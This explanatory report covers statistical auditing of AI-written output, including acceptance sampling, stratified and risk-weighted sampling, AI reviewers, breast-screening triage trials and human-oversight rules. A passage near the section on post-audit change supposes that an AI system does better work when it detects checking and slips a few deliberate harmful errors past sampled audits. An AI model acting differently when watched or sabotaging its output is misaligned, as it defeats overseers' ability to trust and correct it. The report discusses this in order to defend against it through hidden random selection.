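Auditors can disagree a lot about what counts as an error. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes an audit of 300 randomly chosen numbers from the 1,192 that AI agents had added or changed in 40 drafts. Two AI auditors agreed that 13 of the numbers were wrong, about 4%, and disagreed about another nine. If all nine were wrong, the rate would be about 7%. In an earlier audit of cases that weren't randomly chosen, a blind recheck contradicted 17 of the 40 reported errors.

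### Deciding whether to accept a batch

Factories often use audits to decide whether to accept or reject a batch of goods, a method known as acceptance sampling. The factory chooses how many items to inspect and how many defects to allow. It can err by accepting a bad batch or rejecting a good one.

The insurance company could treat each year's letters as a batch. Under all three plans below, a batch with a 1% error rate has only a 5% chance of being accepted, but the chance of accepting a batch with a lower error rate differs greatly between plans.

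| Letters read | Errors allowed | Reading time | Chance of accepting a batch with 0.1% errors | With 0.5% errors | With 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 25 hours | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 475 | 1 | 40 hours | 92% | 31% | 5% |
| 775 | 3 | 65 hours | 99% | 46% | 5% |

The smallest sample can lead to the most reading. Suppose the company reads every letter in a rejected batch, and the true error rate is 0.1%. Under the first plan, it has a 26% chance of having to spend 8,300 more hours reading for little benefit, so the average is almost 2,200 hours. Under the third plan, the average is about 130 hours.

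Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same logic to certify language models. They assume that a model fails too often, and certify it only if the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. They first fix the risk of passing an unreliable model, then work out the risk of rejecting a reliable one.

### Reading some groups more than others

In a stratified sample, the company divides its letters into groups and draws a random sample from each. Suppose 90,000 letters are routine and 10,000 are complicated. The specialists read 150 of each kind and find one error among the routine letters and 15 among the complicated ones. They shouldn't conclude that 16 ÷ 300, or 5.3%, of all letters are wrong, because complicated letters make up half the sample but only a tenth of the total. The correct estimate weights each group by its size:

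0.9 × 0.67% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.6%

Choi and colleagues tested how best to divide expert review among groups of AI answers. They used 8,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, of which GPT-5.5 got 80.54% right, and grouped its responses by stated confidence. They then simulated 5,000 audits, each using 200 labels (expert verdicts on individual answers). The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels, and 2.46 points when labels were allocated in proportion to group size.

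Most of that improvement comes from avoiding a bad design, the equal split across groups. A plain random sample of 200 answers would give a typical error of about 2.8 points. Splitting 200 labels equally gave only the precision of about 75 random ones, because many went to tiny groups. Splitting them in proportion to group size gave the precision of about 250. Proportional stratification therefore needed about a fifth fewer labels than plain random sampling.

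Reading more than a proportional share from groups where errors are common can give a more precise estimate, since a group that is almost all correct gives a steady estimate from few labels. If the company's groups had error rates of 0.67% and 10%, the ideal sample of 300 would include nearly 90 complicated letters, compared with 30 in a proportional sample. The company doesn't know these rates in advance, but it can read a few letters from each group first and then decide how to divide the rest of the sample. For GPT-5.5, even perfect knowledge of the groups would have reduced the typical error only from 2.46 points to 2.41.

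This works even if the AI's stated confidence is inaccurate, because confidence is only used to sort answers into groups, and the error rate is calculated from the experts' labels. On a second set of questions, which involved images, all eight models that Choi and colleagues tested were overconfident, one of them by 59.6 points.

### Looking where errors are likely

Risk-weighted sampling gives riskier outputs a higher chance of being read. Suppose the company reads one in 50 of the letters about large payments and one in 500 of the others. Each wrong letter found in the first group then stands for 50 wrong letters, and each one found in the second stands for 500. If the specialists find four in the first group and one in the second, they estimate 4 × 50 + 1 × 500, or 700, wrong letters in total. Every letter must have some chance of selection, or the estimate will miss errors in the kinds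 of letters that nobody reads.

Testing the inputs most likely to cause failures more often can save a lot of work when errors are concentrated in a few places. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three small models on school maths problems, making about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing names and numbers. In one problem, 82% of a model's failures came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. Their method runs some versions to find which values tend to cause failures, then tests those values more often. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for an equally precise estimate. On another problem, it needed about four to 16 times fewer.

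Those savings are in computer time, because a program can mark the answers to these problems. An insurance company would need specialists to label enough letters to find out where the errors are, and it might have no equivalent of the 2/7. If the company guesses wrong about which groups are risky, the estimate stays correct on average but becomes less precise.

A rougher estimate is sometimes enough. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a method whose estimates came within a factor of three of the reference rate for 30 of 35 kinds of failure. Estimates this accurate can distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000, but they can't show that a model meets a strict limit.

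### Can an AI reviewer reduce the number of expert labels?

An AI reviewer can read all 100,000 letters, and experts can then label a small sample to find out how often it is wrong. Two of its rates matter: the share of correct letters it accepts and the share of wrong letters it accepts. Together they determine how many letters it accepts overall:

share accepted = accuracy × share of correct accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong accepted

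Rearranging this gives the accuracy of the letters:

accuracy = (share accepted − share of wrong accepted) ÷ (share of correct accepted − share of wrong accepted)

Suppose an AI reviewer accepts 93% of all letters, including 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The share of letters that are correct is then (93 − 20) ÷ (95 − 20), or 97.3%, so 2.7% are wrong. But if the reviewer actually accepts 94% of correct letters, 98.6% are correct and only 1.4% are wrong. A one-point error in the reviewer's acceptance rate for correct letters therefore doubles the estimated error rate. Experts have to label many letters to measure that acceptance rate precisely, and having the AI read more letters doesn't make the measurement more precise.

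Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs. On the text questions, only six pairs needed fewer expert labels than a direct audit with no AI reviewer. The saving was largest when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model; a direct audit needed 1.45 times as many labels as that pair. On the questions with images, no pair saved any labels. The comparison also favours the AI reviewer, since it assumes unlimited AI judgements and leaves out the expert labels needed to find enough wrong answers to test it on.

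A reviewer that is usually right can still be of little use in an audit. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 was right about 80% of the time, so a reviewer that approved every answer would have scored about 80% while providing no information.

The result is partly due to the formula, which uses expert labels only to measure the reviewer. Prediction-powered inference uses them more fully. It adjusts the error rate that the AI reviewer reports for all the letters by the average difference between the experts' and the AI's judgements on letters that both have judged. If the AI reports 5% overall, and its rate on the shared letters is three points higher than the experts', the estimate is 2%. The company can also give the AI's judgements less weight when they are less informative. With the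 ideal weight, the estimate is never worse than one based on the labels alone, but a company with few labels may choose the weight badly.

### Why the saving is often limited to half

Even the best method has a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that the AI's judgements can be worth at most this multiple of the expert labels:

maximum multiple = 1 ÷ (1 − r²)

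Here r is the correlation between the AI reviewer's verdicts and the true ones. They proved that r² can't exceed one half if the AI reviewer is no more accurate at judging than the other model is at the task. In that case the multiple is at most two, so the AI reviewer can save at most half the labels.

For example, suppose an AI writes 1,000 letters and 30 are wrong. One AI reviewer flags all 30, along with 30 correct letters, and another approves everything. Both reviewers make 30 mistakes, so they are right 97% of the time, the same as the AI that wrote the letters. The first reviewer makes each expert label worth about 1.9 labels, close to the limit, because half the letters it flags are wrong, while the second doesn't reduce the number of expert labels needed.

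The proof applies when each verdict is either right or wrong, the experts label a plain random sample, the method gives the correct answer on average, and the reviewer is right at least half the time. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible savings on real data and almost always found a multiple below two, often well below. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the exception came when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the AI give probabilities instead of verdicts helped somewhat, but the multiple stayed below two when the model being judged was stronger than its judge.

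The limit rises when judging is much easier than doing the task. Dorner and colleagues show that if the reviewer makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model it judges, the maximum multiple increases from two to 20. This could apply to a reviewer that compares quotations with their sources, but probably not to one that has to interpret the same policy clauses as the AI author.

Newer methods are modestly more accurate. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) keep the AI reviewer's estimated error rates within a plausible range. This reduced the average squared error of the estimate by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also divided the outputs into groups.

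### Auditing only where it could change a decision

An organisation that wants to know which of two systems is better needs fewer labels. If both systems give the same answer to a question, checking that answer can't change which one wins.

*Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) gives auditors a stopping rule. After each check, the auditor calculates whether any rival could still overtake the leader if every unchecked answer favored that rival. If none could, the auditor can stop. The conclusion is certain for that batch and doesn't rely on probability.

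Bui and Mai applied the rule to 48 AI-written reports on electricity demand in Singapore. Two procedures disagreed on only five reports, and checking those five proved that the procedures were equally accurate. But it did not reveal how often both were wrong. When Bui and Mai checked all 48 reports, they found that each procedure was right on only eight.

Choosing carefully which disagreement to check next reduced the number of checks, compared with the best fixed order, by only 6.9% on one set of questions and 1.2% on another.

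The study also shows why a company should test an AI reviewer on the actual job. Two models each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly on their own. They then reviewed another model's answers, 786 of which were correct. One fixed 93 errors and spoiled 66 correct answers, raising the total to 813. The other fixed 98 errors but spoiled 122 correct answers, lowering it to 762, which was worse than no review.

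### When the errors come in clusters

If the company picks letters at random from the whole year, the rule of three holds no matter how the errors are distributed. The rule fails if the specialists read 300 letters from the same week or the same template, because those letters are likely to be right or wrong together.

*VeRA* (2026) describes a way of generating new test questions. Experts checked 209 generated questions and found no errors, which implies an error rate below 1.4%. But many of the questions were variations on each other and shared a program that calculated the answers. Counting each family of questions once leaves 149 independent checks, which raises the limit to 2.0%.

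When errors cluster, the overall error rate can also be low despite a serious failure. Suppose the AI misreads a clause that affects 500 customers and gets all 500 letters wrong. The overall error rate is 0.5%, and a sample of 300 letters has a 22% chance of including none of the wrong ones. To show that the rate is below 1% for each of 20 types of policy, the company would need to check about 300 letters of each type and find no errors. That is 6,000 letters and 500 hours, 20 times as much as an audit of the overall rate.

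### When things change after the audit

An audit in January provides no evidence about letters written in July by a new model or under a new policy. Insurance Thought Leadership recommends extra review after changes to the model or its data, a rise in complaints, or a new product.

A company can also spread its audit over the year to catch changes nobody told it about. Reading 300 of 100,000 letters a year is about six a week. If the error rate suddenly rose to 5%, the specialists would find an error after about three and a half weeks on average. By then the company would have sent more than 300 letters with errors. An audit at this rate can reveal a lasting problem, but it's too slow to prevent much harm.

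An AI system might also do better work when it can tell that people are checking, as in a trial period or a recognisable test, than it does afterwards. To guard against this, the company can pick letters at random after the AI has finished them and hide the selection from the AI. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a system that decides at random, as each case arrives, whether a person labels it. The chance of selection can vary from case to case.

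Unpredictable selection prevents an AI system from skewing the estimate, but it gives little protection against a few deliberate errors. If an AI system wrote ten harmful letters among 100,000, an audit of 300 would have a 97% chance of missing all of them.

### When can the auditors stop?

Continuous auditing makes it tempting to stop as soon as the results look good. Suppose the company reads 300 letters and finds an error, so it reads on to 475 to try the second acceptance plan and, if that fails, to 775 to try the third. Each plan alone has a 5% chance of accepting a batch with 1% errors, but trying them in turn raises that chance to about 10%.

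*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) gives the same warning for developers checking whether an update has made a model better or worse. Both use methods that remain valid whenever the auditor stops.

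One such method works like a series of bets. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses it to audit labels in datasets, and the insurance company could use a simple version to test whether its error rate is at least 1%. The company starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that each sampled letter is correct, at odds that would be fair if exactly 1% were wrong. If the error rate is 1% or more, the company can't expect to make money, and its chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. If it reaches £20, it can stop sampling and conclude that the rate is below 1%.

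If the company bets everything each time, it turns £1 into £20 after 298 correct letters, which is the rule of three again, but a single error loses all the money. Betting half its money each time lets the company carry on after an error, but reaching £20 then takes about 595 correct letters, roughly twice as many, plus about 138 more for each error.

### A prescription service that plans to use sampling

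Utah is testing a move from full expert review to sampled audits. Since January 2026, patients there have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines through an AI service called Doctronic. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), doctors are due to review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same numbers but counts patients rather than requests. A co-founder of Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that the company would check a random 10% after the first 250 in each category.

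If all 250 reviews in a group found no errors, they would indicate an error rate below about 1.2%, provided that later patients resembled the first 250. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months. The figure rose to 97% after a second doctor reviewed the cases the first had questioned. This second review could only raise the figure, because it left out the renewals the first doctor had approved. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

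By April, the Utah Office of AI Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. The pilot was still in this first phase in August.

The planned 10% sample would be small at the current volume. Nonalgorithmic cites figures Doctronic gave the state, which show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. A 10% sample of 600 renewals is 60 cases, and even if the AI got all 60 right, its true error rate could plausibly be nearly 5%. With a million renewals, a 10% sample would mean 100,000 reviews, far more than doctors would need to estimate the overall error rate precisely.

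## What happens when AI decides which cases experts read?

A sampled audit picks cases at random, so experts spend most of their time on cases with nothing wrong. In triage, a model scores each case for risk, and experts spend more time on the riskiest cases and less, or none, on the safest.

The insurance company could score its letters this way and have a specialist read every letter that scores above a chosen threshold. Suppose the 20,000 letters with the highest scores include 1,600 of the 2,000 wrong ones. Reading them takes about 1,700 hours instead of 8,300, or roughly one hour per wrong letter found. Lowering the threshold to include 20,000 more letters would take another 1,700 hours and might catch only 200 more wrong letters, at more than eight hours each, while the remaining 200 wrong letters would still go out unread.

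The threshold therefore determines how many more hours experts must work for each extra error they have a chance to catch. The best measurements of this tradeoff come from breast screening.

### Sweden's MASAI trial

In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening with AI triage. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that, for the triage group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

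The software also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or more. Radiologists looked at the images before turning the marks on. The 0.7% of cases that the software failed to score went to two readers.

The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

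| | AI triage | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%. Interval cancers are cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

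The trial mainly tested whether triage would lead to many more interval cancers. The researchers decided in advance to accept an increase of at most 20%, known as the non-inferiority margin. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 1.18. Triage passed because the top of that range is below 1.20. The result doesn't establish that triage reduces interval cancers, and an increase of up to 18%, or about three more per 10,000 women, is still possible.

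The improvement in sensitivity is also hard to interpret, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but the group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the difference. Without AI, many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found later or not at all. Finding a slow-growing tumour early can spare a woman harsher treatment, but it can also lead to treatment she didn't need. Hernström and colleagues found the types of cancer somewhat reassuring, because the increase was mostly in small invasive tumours, with no increase in the lowest-grade tumours that hadn't spread into surrounding tissue.

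MASAI tested triage and the marks together, so it can't show that triage alone would be safe. An earlier meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite suggests a second reader finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Without a second reader for anyone in the AI group, radiologists might therefore have missed about 23 more cancers, but the marks and scores may have more than made up for that. Any automation bias the scores caused didn't outweigh their benefits here, though Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on AI too much over time.

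The trial took place in one Swedish region, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and only those with more than two years' experience could read an examination alone.

### Where the saving comes from

While every case keeps at least one reader, the arithmetic is simple:

readings per case = 1 + share of cases read twice

If a tenth of cases get two readers and the rest get one, the average is 1.1 readings per case instead of 2, a 45% reduction. In MASAI, 7.2% of examinations scored 10, which would give a reduction of about 46%. The measured reduction was slightly smaller, mainly because the count of readings includes consensus meetings, where two radiologists look again at a difficult case.

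Even a perfect AI system couldn't save more than half of the readings this way, because the first reader still reads every case. The same limit applies to the UK's EDITH trial, which will test whether AI can replace the second reader for 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

This kind of triage saves no reading time where only one expert reads each case. In *Why all mammograms should incorporate AI*, Topol questions whether American screening would see the same saving, because it relies on a single radiologist. The insurance company also has only one specialist read each letter, so it can save reading time only by leaving some letters unread or getting specialists to read them faster.

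The researchers didn't time the radiologists, so it's unclear whether the 44% cut in readings also cut their hours by 44%. At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the 48,444 fewer readings would save about 970 hours. The actual saving may be smaller, because nearly all the readings that triage removed were of lower-scoring examinations, which may be quicker to read than average.

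Reading mammograms is also a small part of a breast radiologist's job. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) estimated that replacing one of the two readers with AI throughout Norway's screening programme would cut reading time from 6.5 person-years to 3.3. The programme's radiologists fill about 71 full-time positions, so reading would fall from 9% to 4.5% of their time. The estimate is based on staffing records and an assumed one minute per reading, not on a trial.

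Radiologists spend more of their time on other parts of screening than on reading. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each woman called back for further tests, which is equivalent to 60 readings. If AI raised the share of women called back from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra tests would take more time than AI had saved on reading. By the same figures, the saving would disappear if about 4.9% of women were called back.

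MASAI was far from that point. Radiologists recalled 83 more women in the AI group, which would take about 83 hours by the Norwegian estimate. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that recalls in Denmark's programme fell by about a fifth and reading work by 33.5% after AI came into use. Denmark may therefore have saved time on both, but its figures don't come from a randomised trial.

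The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the EDITH trial but warns that AI won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Judging by the Norwegian figures, AI would probably free too few, since halving the reading there frees about three full-time radiologists nationwide.

### When nobody reads the low-risk scans

To save more than half, a programme has to leave some examinations to the AI alone. MASAI didn't do this, but its results give an idea of what would happen. Lång and colleagues report how many cancers radiologists found at each level of risk among roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

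| AI score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If nobody had read the examinations that scored 1 to 7, radiologists would have done about 80% fewer readings than with two readers for every examination. At 50 examinations an hour, they spent about 100 hours on this group for each cancer they found in it. Without those readings, screening would have missed up to six of the 244 cancers it found, or 2.5%. Some of the women with those cancers might have reached a doctor anyway, because radiologists also called women back when they reported symptoms such as a lump.

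Whether 100 hours is too long to spend finding one cancer depends on what else the radiologists could do. They might find more cancers by seeing women with symptoms sooner. According to the medical journal AJMC (2026), Jessie Gommers, who led the final MASAI analysis, hopes AI will free radiologists for such work. But she says the results don't support replacing them, because at least one radiologist still read every examination.

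The right threshold is hard to judge because missed cancers can rise suddenly. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* reports an older simulation on past mammograms. The first two columns below give its results, and the others apply them to a hypothetical programme that screens 100,000 women and finds 600 cancers, with two one-minute readings per woman.

| Share left unread | Share of detected cancers missed | Cancers missed | Reading time saved |
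|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 60% of scores | 0% | 0 | 2,000 hours |
| Lowest 70% | 0.3% | About 2 | 2,333 hours |
| Lowest 80% | 2.6% | About 16 | 2,667 hours |

Each 10-point step saves 333 hours, but the step from 60% to 70% saves about 185 hours per additional missed cancer, and the step from 70% to 80% saves only about 24.

A newer study of 30,724 Norwegian examinations, which used a more detailed kind of breast imaging, gave a similar result. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, report that sending radiologists only the high-risk examinations could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

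These estimates share a weakness. The researchers looked back at examinations that radiologists had already read, and counted a cancer as missed only if those radiologists had found it. They didn't observe how radiologists behave when they know that AI has removed the easy cases. A radiologist who sees cancer more often might pay closer attention or call back too many women.

Spanish researchers tried the approach in a prospective study of 31,301 women. AI excluded about two-thirds of the examinations from human reading, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Workload fell by 63.6%, well above the 50% ceiling. The detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the share of women called back rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

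The additional recalls would use up about a third of the time saved. If two radiologists would otherwise spend a minute each on every examination, a 63.6% cut saves about 21 hours per 1,000 women. Seven more of those women need further tests, which take seven hours in total by the Norwegian estimate. One of these recalls might lead to an additional cancer diagnosis.

The detection rate can rise even when there are cancers in the examinations that nobody reads. AI could help radiologists find ten more cancers in the examinations they read but cause three to be missed in those they don't, and the total found would still go up. Interval cancers among the women whose examinations nobody read are a better test of whether those examinations were free of cancer.

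Thresholds also need checking after a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%, but both gave that score to only about 45% of interval cancers. The update made the software better at flagging cancers that radiologists already find, but not those they miss.

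### Research papers and legal documents

Triage can also help people search a large collection of text. A systematic review tries to gather every study on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. Researchers search databases broadly and then read thousands of titles and abstracts, most of them irrelevant. With triage, a model learns from their first decisions and moves the abstracts most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue, so they can save time by stopping before they have read everything.

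Suppose a search returns 10,000 abstracts, and the reviewers have found 190 relevant studies in the first 4,000. Stopping there would save 60% of the reading, but they don't know how many relevant studies they would miss. If they read 300 of the other 6,000 at random and find nothing relevant, as many as 58 relevant studies could plausibly remain, so they may have found only 77% of the total. To be confident they had found 95%, they would need to read about 1,550 of the remaining abstracts and find nothing relevant. That would reduce the saving from 60% to about 44%.

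Lawyers face a similar task when a court requires their client to hand over all relevant documents. They label some documents, a model scores the rest, and the low-scoring ones go into a discard pile. The lawyers then read only a random sample of that pile to estimate how many relevant documents they missed.

For example, suppose a company has a million documents. Lawyers read 150,000 and find 45,000 relevant ones, leaving 850,000 in the discard pile. They sample 1,500 of these and find nine relevant documents, or 0.6%. The estimate for the whole pile is

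0.6% × 850,000 = 5,100 missed documents

The share of relevant documents found, known as recall, is then

45,000 ÷ (45,000 + 5,100) = about 90%

The estimate is based on only nine documents, so the true number missed could plausibly be from 2,300 to 9,700, and recall from 82% to 95%. But reading the sample takes less than 0.2% of the effort of reading the whole pile.

A search can miss most of the relevant documents and still leave a low error rate in the discard pile. If the lawyers had found only 2,000 relevant documents, the same 0.6% would mean they had missed more than twice as many as they found. Sampling also gives every document equal weight, so it does little to guard against missing the one email that decides the case.

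The same method would work badly for mammograms. Among the MASAI examinations that scored 1 to 7, radiologists found about one cancer in 5,000. A sample of 1,500 would contain none of these cancers about three-quarters of the time, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit of one in 500, ten times the rate radiologists found. Cancer is too rare to measure with a small sample, so screening programmes need interval cancers to learn what they missed.

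### Which uses of language models could work the same way?

Mammograms suit triage because the question is always whether the image shows signs of cancer. Among tasks where AI flags something in an image, Sánchez finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and bowel examinations. Sorting a collection of abstracts or legal documents also involves a single question, though it differs between projects.

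A legal brief can go wrong in dozens of ways. It may cite an invented case, leave out an important one or make an argument that will annoy the judge. A single risk score would have to cover all of these, and a model that is good at spotting invented cases might give a low score to a brief with a terrible argument. Open-ended diagnosis, engineering designs and investment advice present the same problem.

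Screening also produces enough cases to test a threshold. Transpara's developers used more than 200,000 examinations, and MASAI needed about 100,000 women because interval cancers are rare. If a law firm wrote 500 briefs a year with AI and 2% contained a serious error, it would have 10 such briefs a year. In a trial that split the briefs evenly between two groups, it would take about 19 years for one group to have as many errors as MASAI's control group had interval cancers.

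By then the firm would have changed models many times. MASAI enrolled its last woman in December 2022 but published its main result only in January 2026, after a newer version of the software had appeared. Language models change faster, and the same model can behave differently after someone rewrites its instructions, so a threshold from last year's trial may no longer be reliable.

The third advantage of screening is that many missed cancers eventually become apparent. Researchers can match the women, including those the AI considered low-risk, against a cancer registry. Some interval cancers weren't visible at screening, so not all of them are mistakes. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which about 20% to 30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that the MASAI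 team is reviewing the interval cancers in its trial to find out which ones screening missed.

Many errors by language models never come to light in this way. A patient who gets poor advice from a chatbot may recover anyway or blame the illness. If an AI-written report on a company leaves out a serious risk, investors may not learn of it for years, and may then attribute their losses to bad luck. Readers of a research summary can't tell from the summary alone whether it leaves out an important study.

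The insurance company's letters fall somewhere in between. There are plenty of them, and most deal with the same question of whether the policy covers the claim and for how much. But complaints are a biased record of mistakes, because customers who are paid too little may not realise it and those who are paid too much have no reason to complain.

The company also has a problem that MASAI didn't have. Transpara scores images, whereas the company's model would score letters written by another AI. If both models are prone to the same errors, the scoring model will miss them and experts won't read the letters that contain them.

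To find out, the company could have the model score letters for a few months while specialists still read all of them without seeing the scores. This trial wouldn't save time, but it would show how many of the errors specialists find would have been missed at each threshold. Once specialists stop reading every letter, the company could still send them a random sample of the letters they would otherwise skip, as lawyers do with the discard pile.

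## Which rules still require a person to check or sign?

Even if the insurance company showed that its specialists could safely skip the lowest-scoring letters, the law might still require somebody to read them. Rules on human oversight differ in what they require, and only some prevent an organisation from saving expert time.

| What the rule asks for | Example | Can automatic checks save expert time? |
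|---|---|---|
| A person checks every item | The US Tenth Circuit's rule on citations | Only by making each check quicker |
| A person is able to intervene | Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for most high-risk systems | Yes |
| A person answers for the result | Florida's rule on signed court filings | Yes, but the signer must still read the document |
| Evidence that the process works | Aviation's rules on software tools | Yes, once the evidence exists |

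### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets extra requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or act as a safety component in a medical device. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that those people be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

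Nothing in this list requires a person to review each output. A bank could let an AI system score thousands of loan applications a day, as long as its staff could monitor the system and overrule any score. But the oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a regulator could decide that some uses need case-by-case review. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

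Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a railway station against a watchlist, has a stricter rule. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it. Acting on 100 matches therefore takes at least 200 checks, but nobody has to check the faces that the system didn't match. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the two people can come from different organisations, and one can be the system's operator. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and these are some of the most likely uses.

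None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) exempts systems in use by those dates unless their designs later change significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

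The insurance company's letters about burst pipes are probably outside Article 14, because the Act's list covers insurance only where AI assesses risks or sets prices for life and health policies. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, is more relevant because it restricts significant decisions made entirely by machine. Where it allows such decisions under a contract, customers can ask for a person to intervene. If 2% of 100,000 customers asked, and each request took 20 minutes, the company would need about 670 hours a year, compared with 8,300 to read every letter.

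Another part of the AI Act lets publishers label AI-written text instead of having a person review it. Since August 2026, they have had to label such text on matters of public interest unless it has had substantive human review or editorial control, as Gibson (2026) explains in *Human oversight the real safeguard as AI content rules come into effect*.

### What lawyers must check

In July 2024 the American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512, its advice on how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a small set of contracts and found its summaries accurate doesn't necessarily have to read every other contract it summarises. But before submitting anything to a court, lawyers must review the AI's output, including its analysis and citations.

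The opinion also allows less independent verification of tools designed for legal work, particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with them. A critic in the National Law Review calls this guidance wrong. Brief good experience is weak evidence, since ten memos without an error are consistent with a tool that makes errors in about one memo in four.

Courts have since written their own rules. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), whoever signs a filing represents that they have read it and that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule doesn't say how to check the authorities, so a firm could use software to look up each citation. If the software is wrong, the signer risks penalties that range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Florida's lower courts can no longer add their own requirements to disclose AI use.

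New York allows lawyers to use AI without disclosing it, but they must carefully review each paper and "independently ensure" that it contains nothing fabricated (New York Unified Court System, *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System*, 2026). Connecticut requires independent verification of all citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). A lawyer could argue that looking up a case in a legal database counts as independent verification, because the database doesn't rely on the AI that wrote the citation.

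A new rule in the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, requires lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). From the start of 2027, the court can strike the document, dismiss the appeal or impose a fine if they violate the rule.

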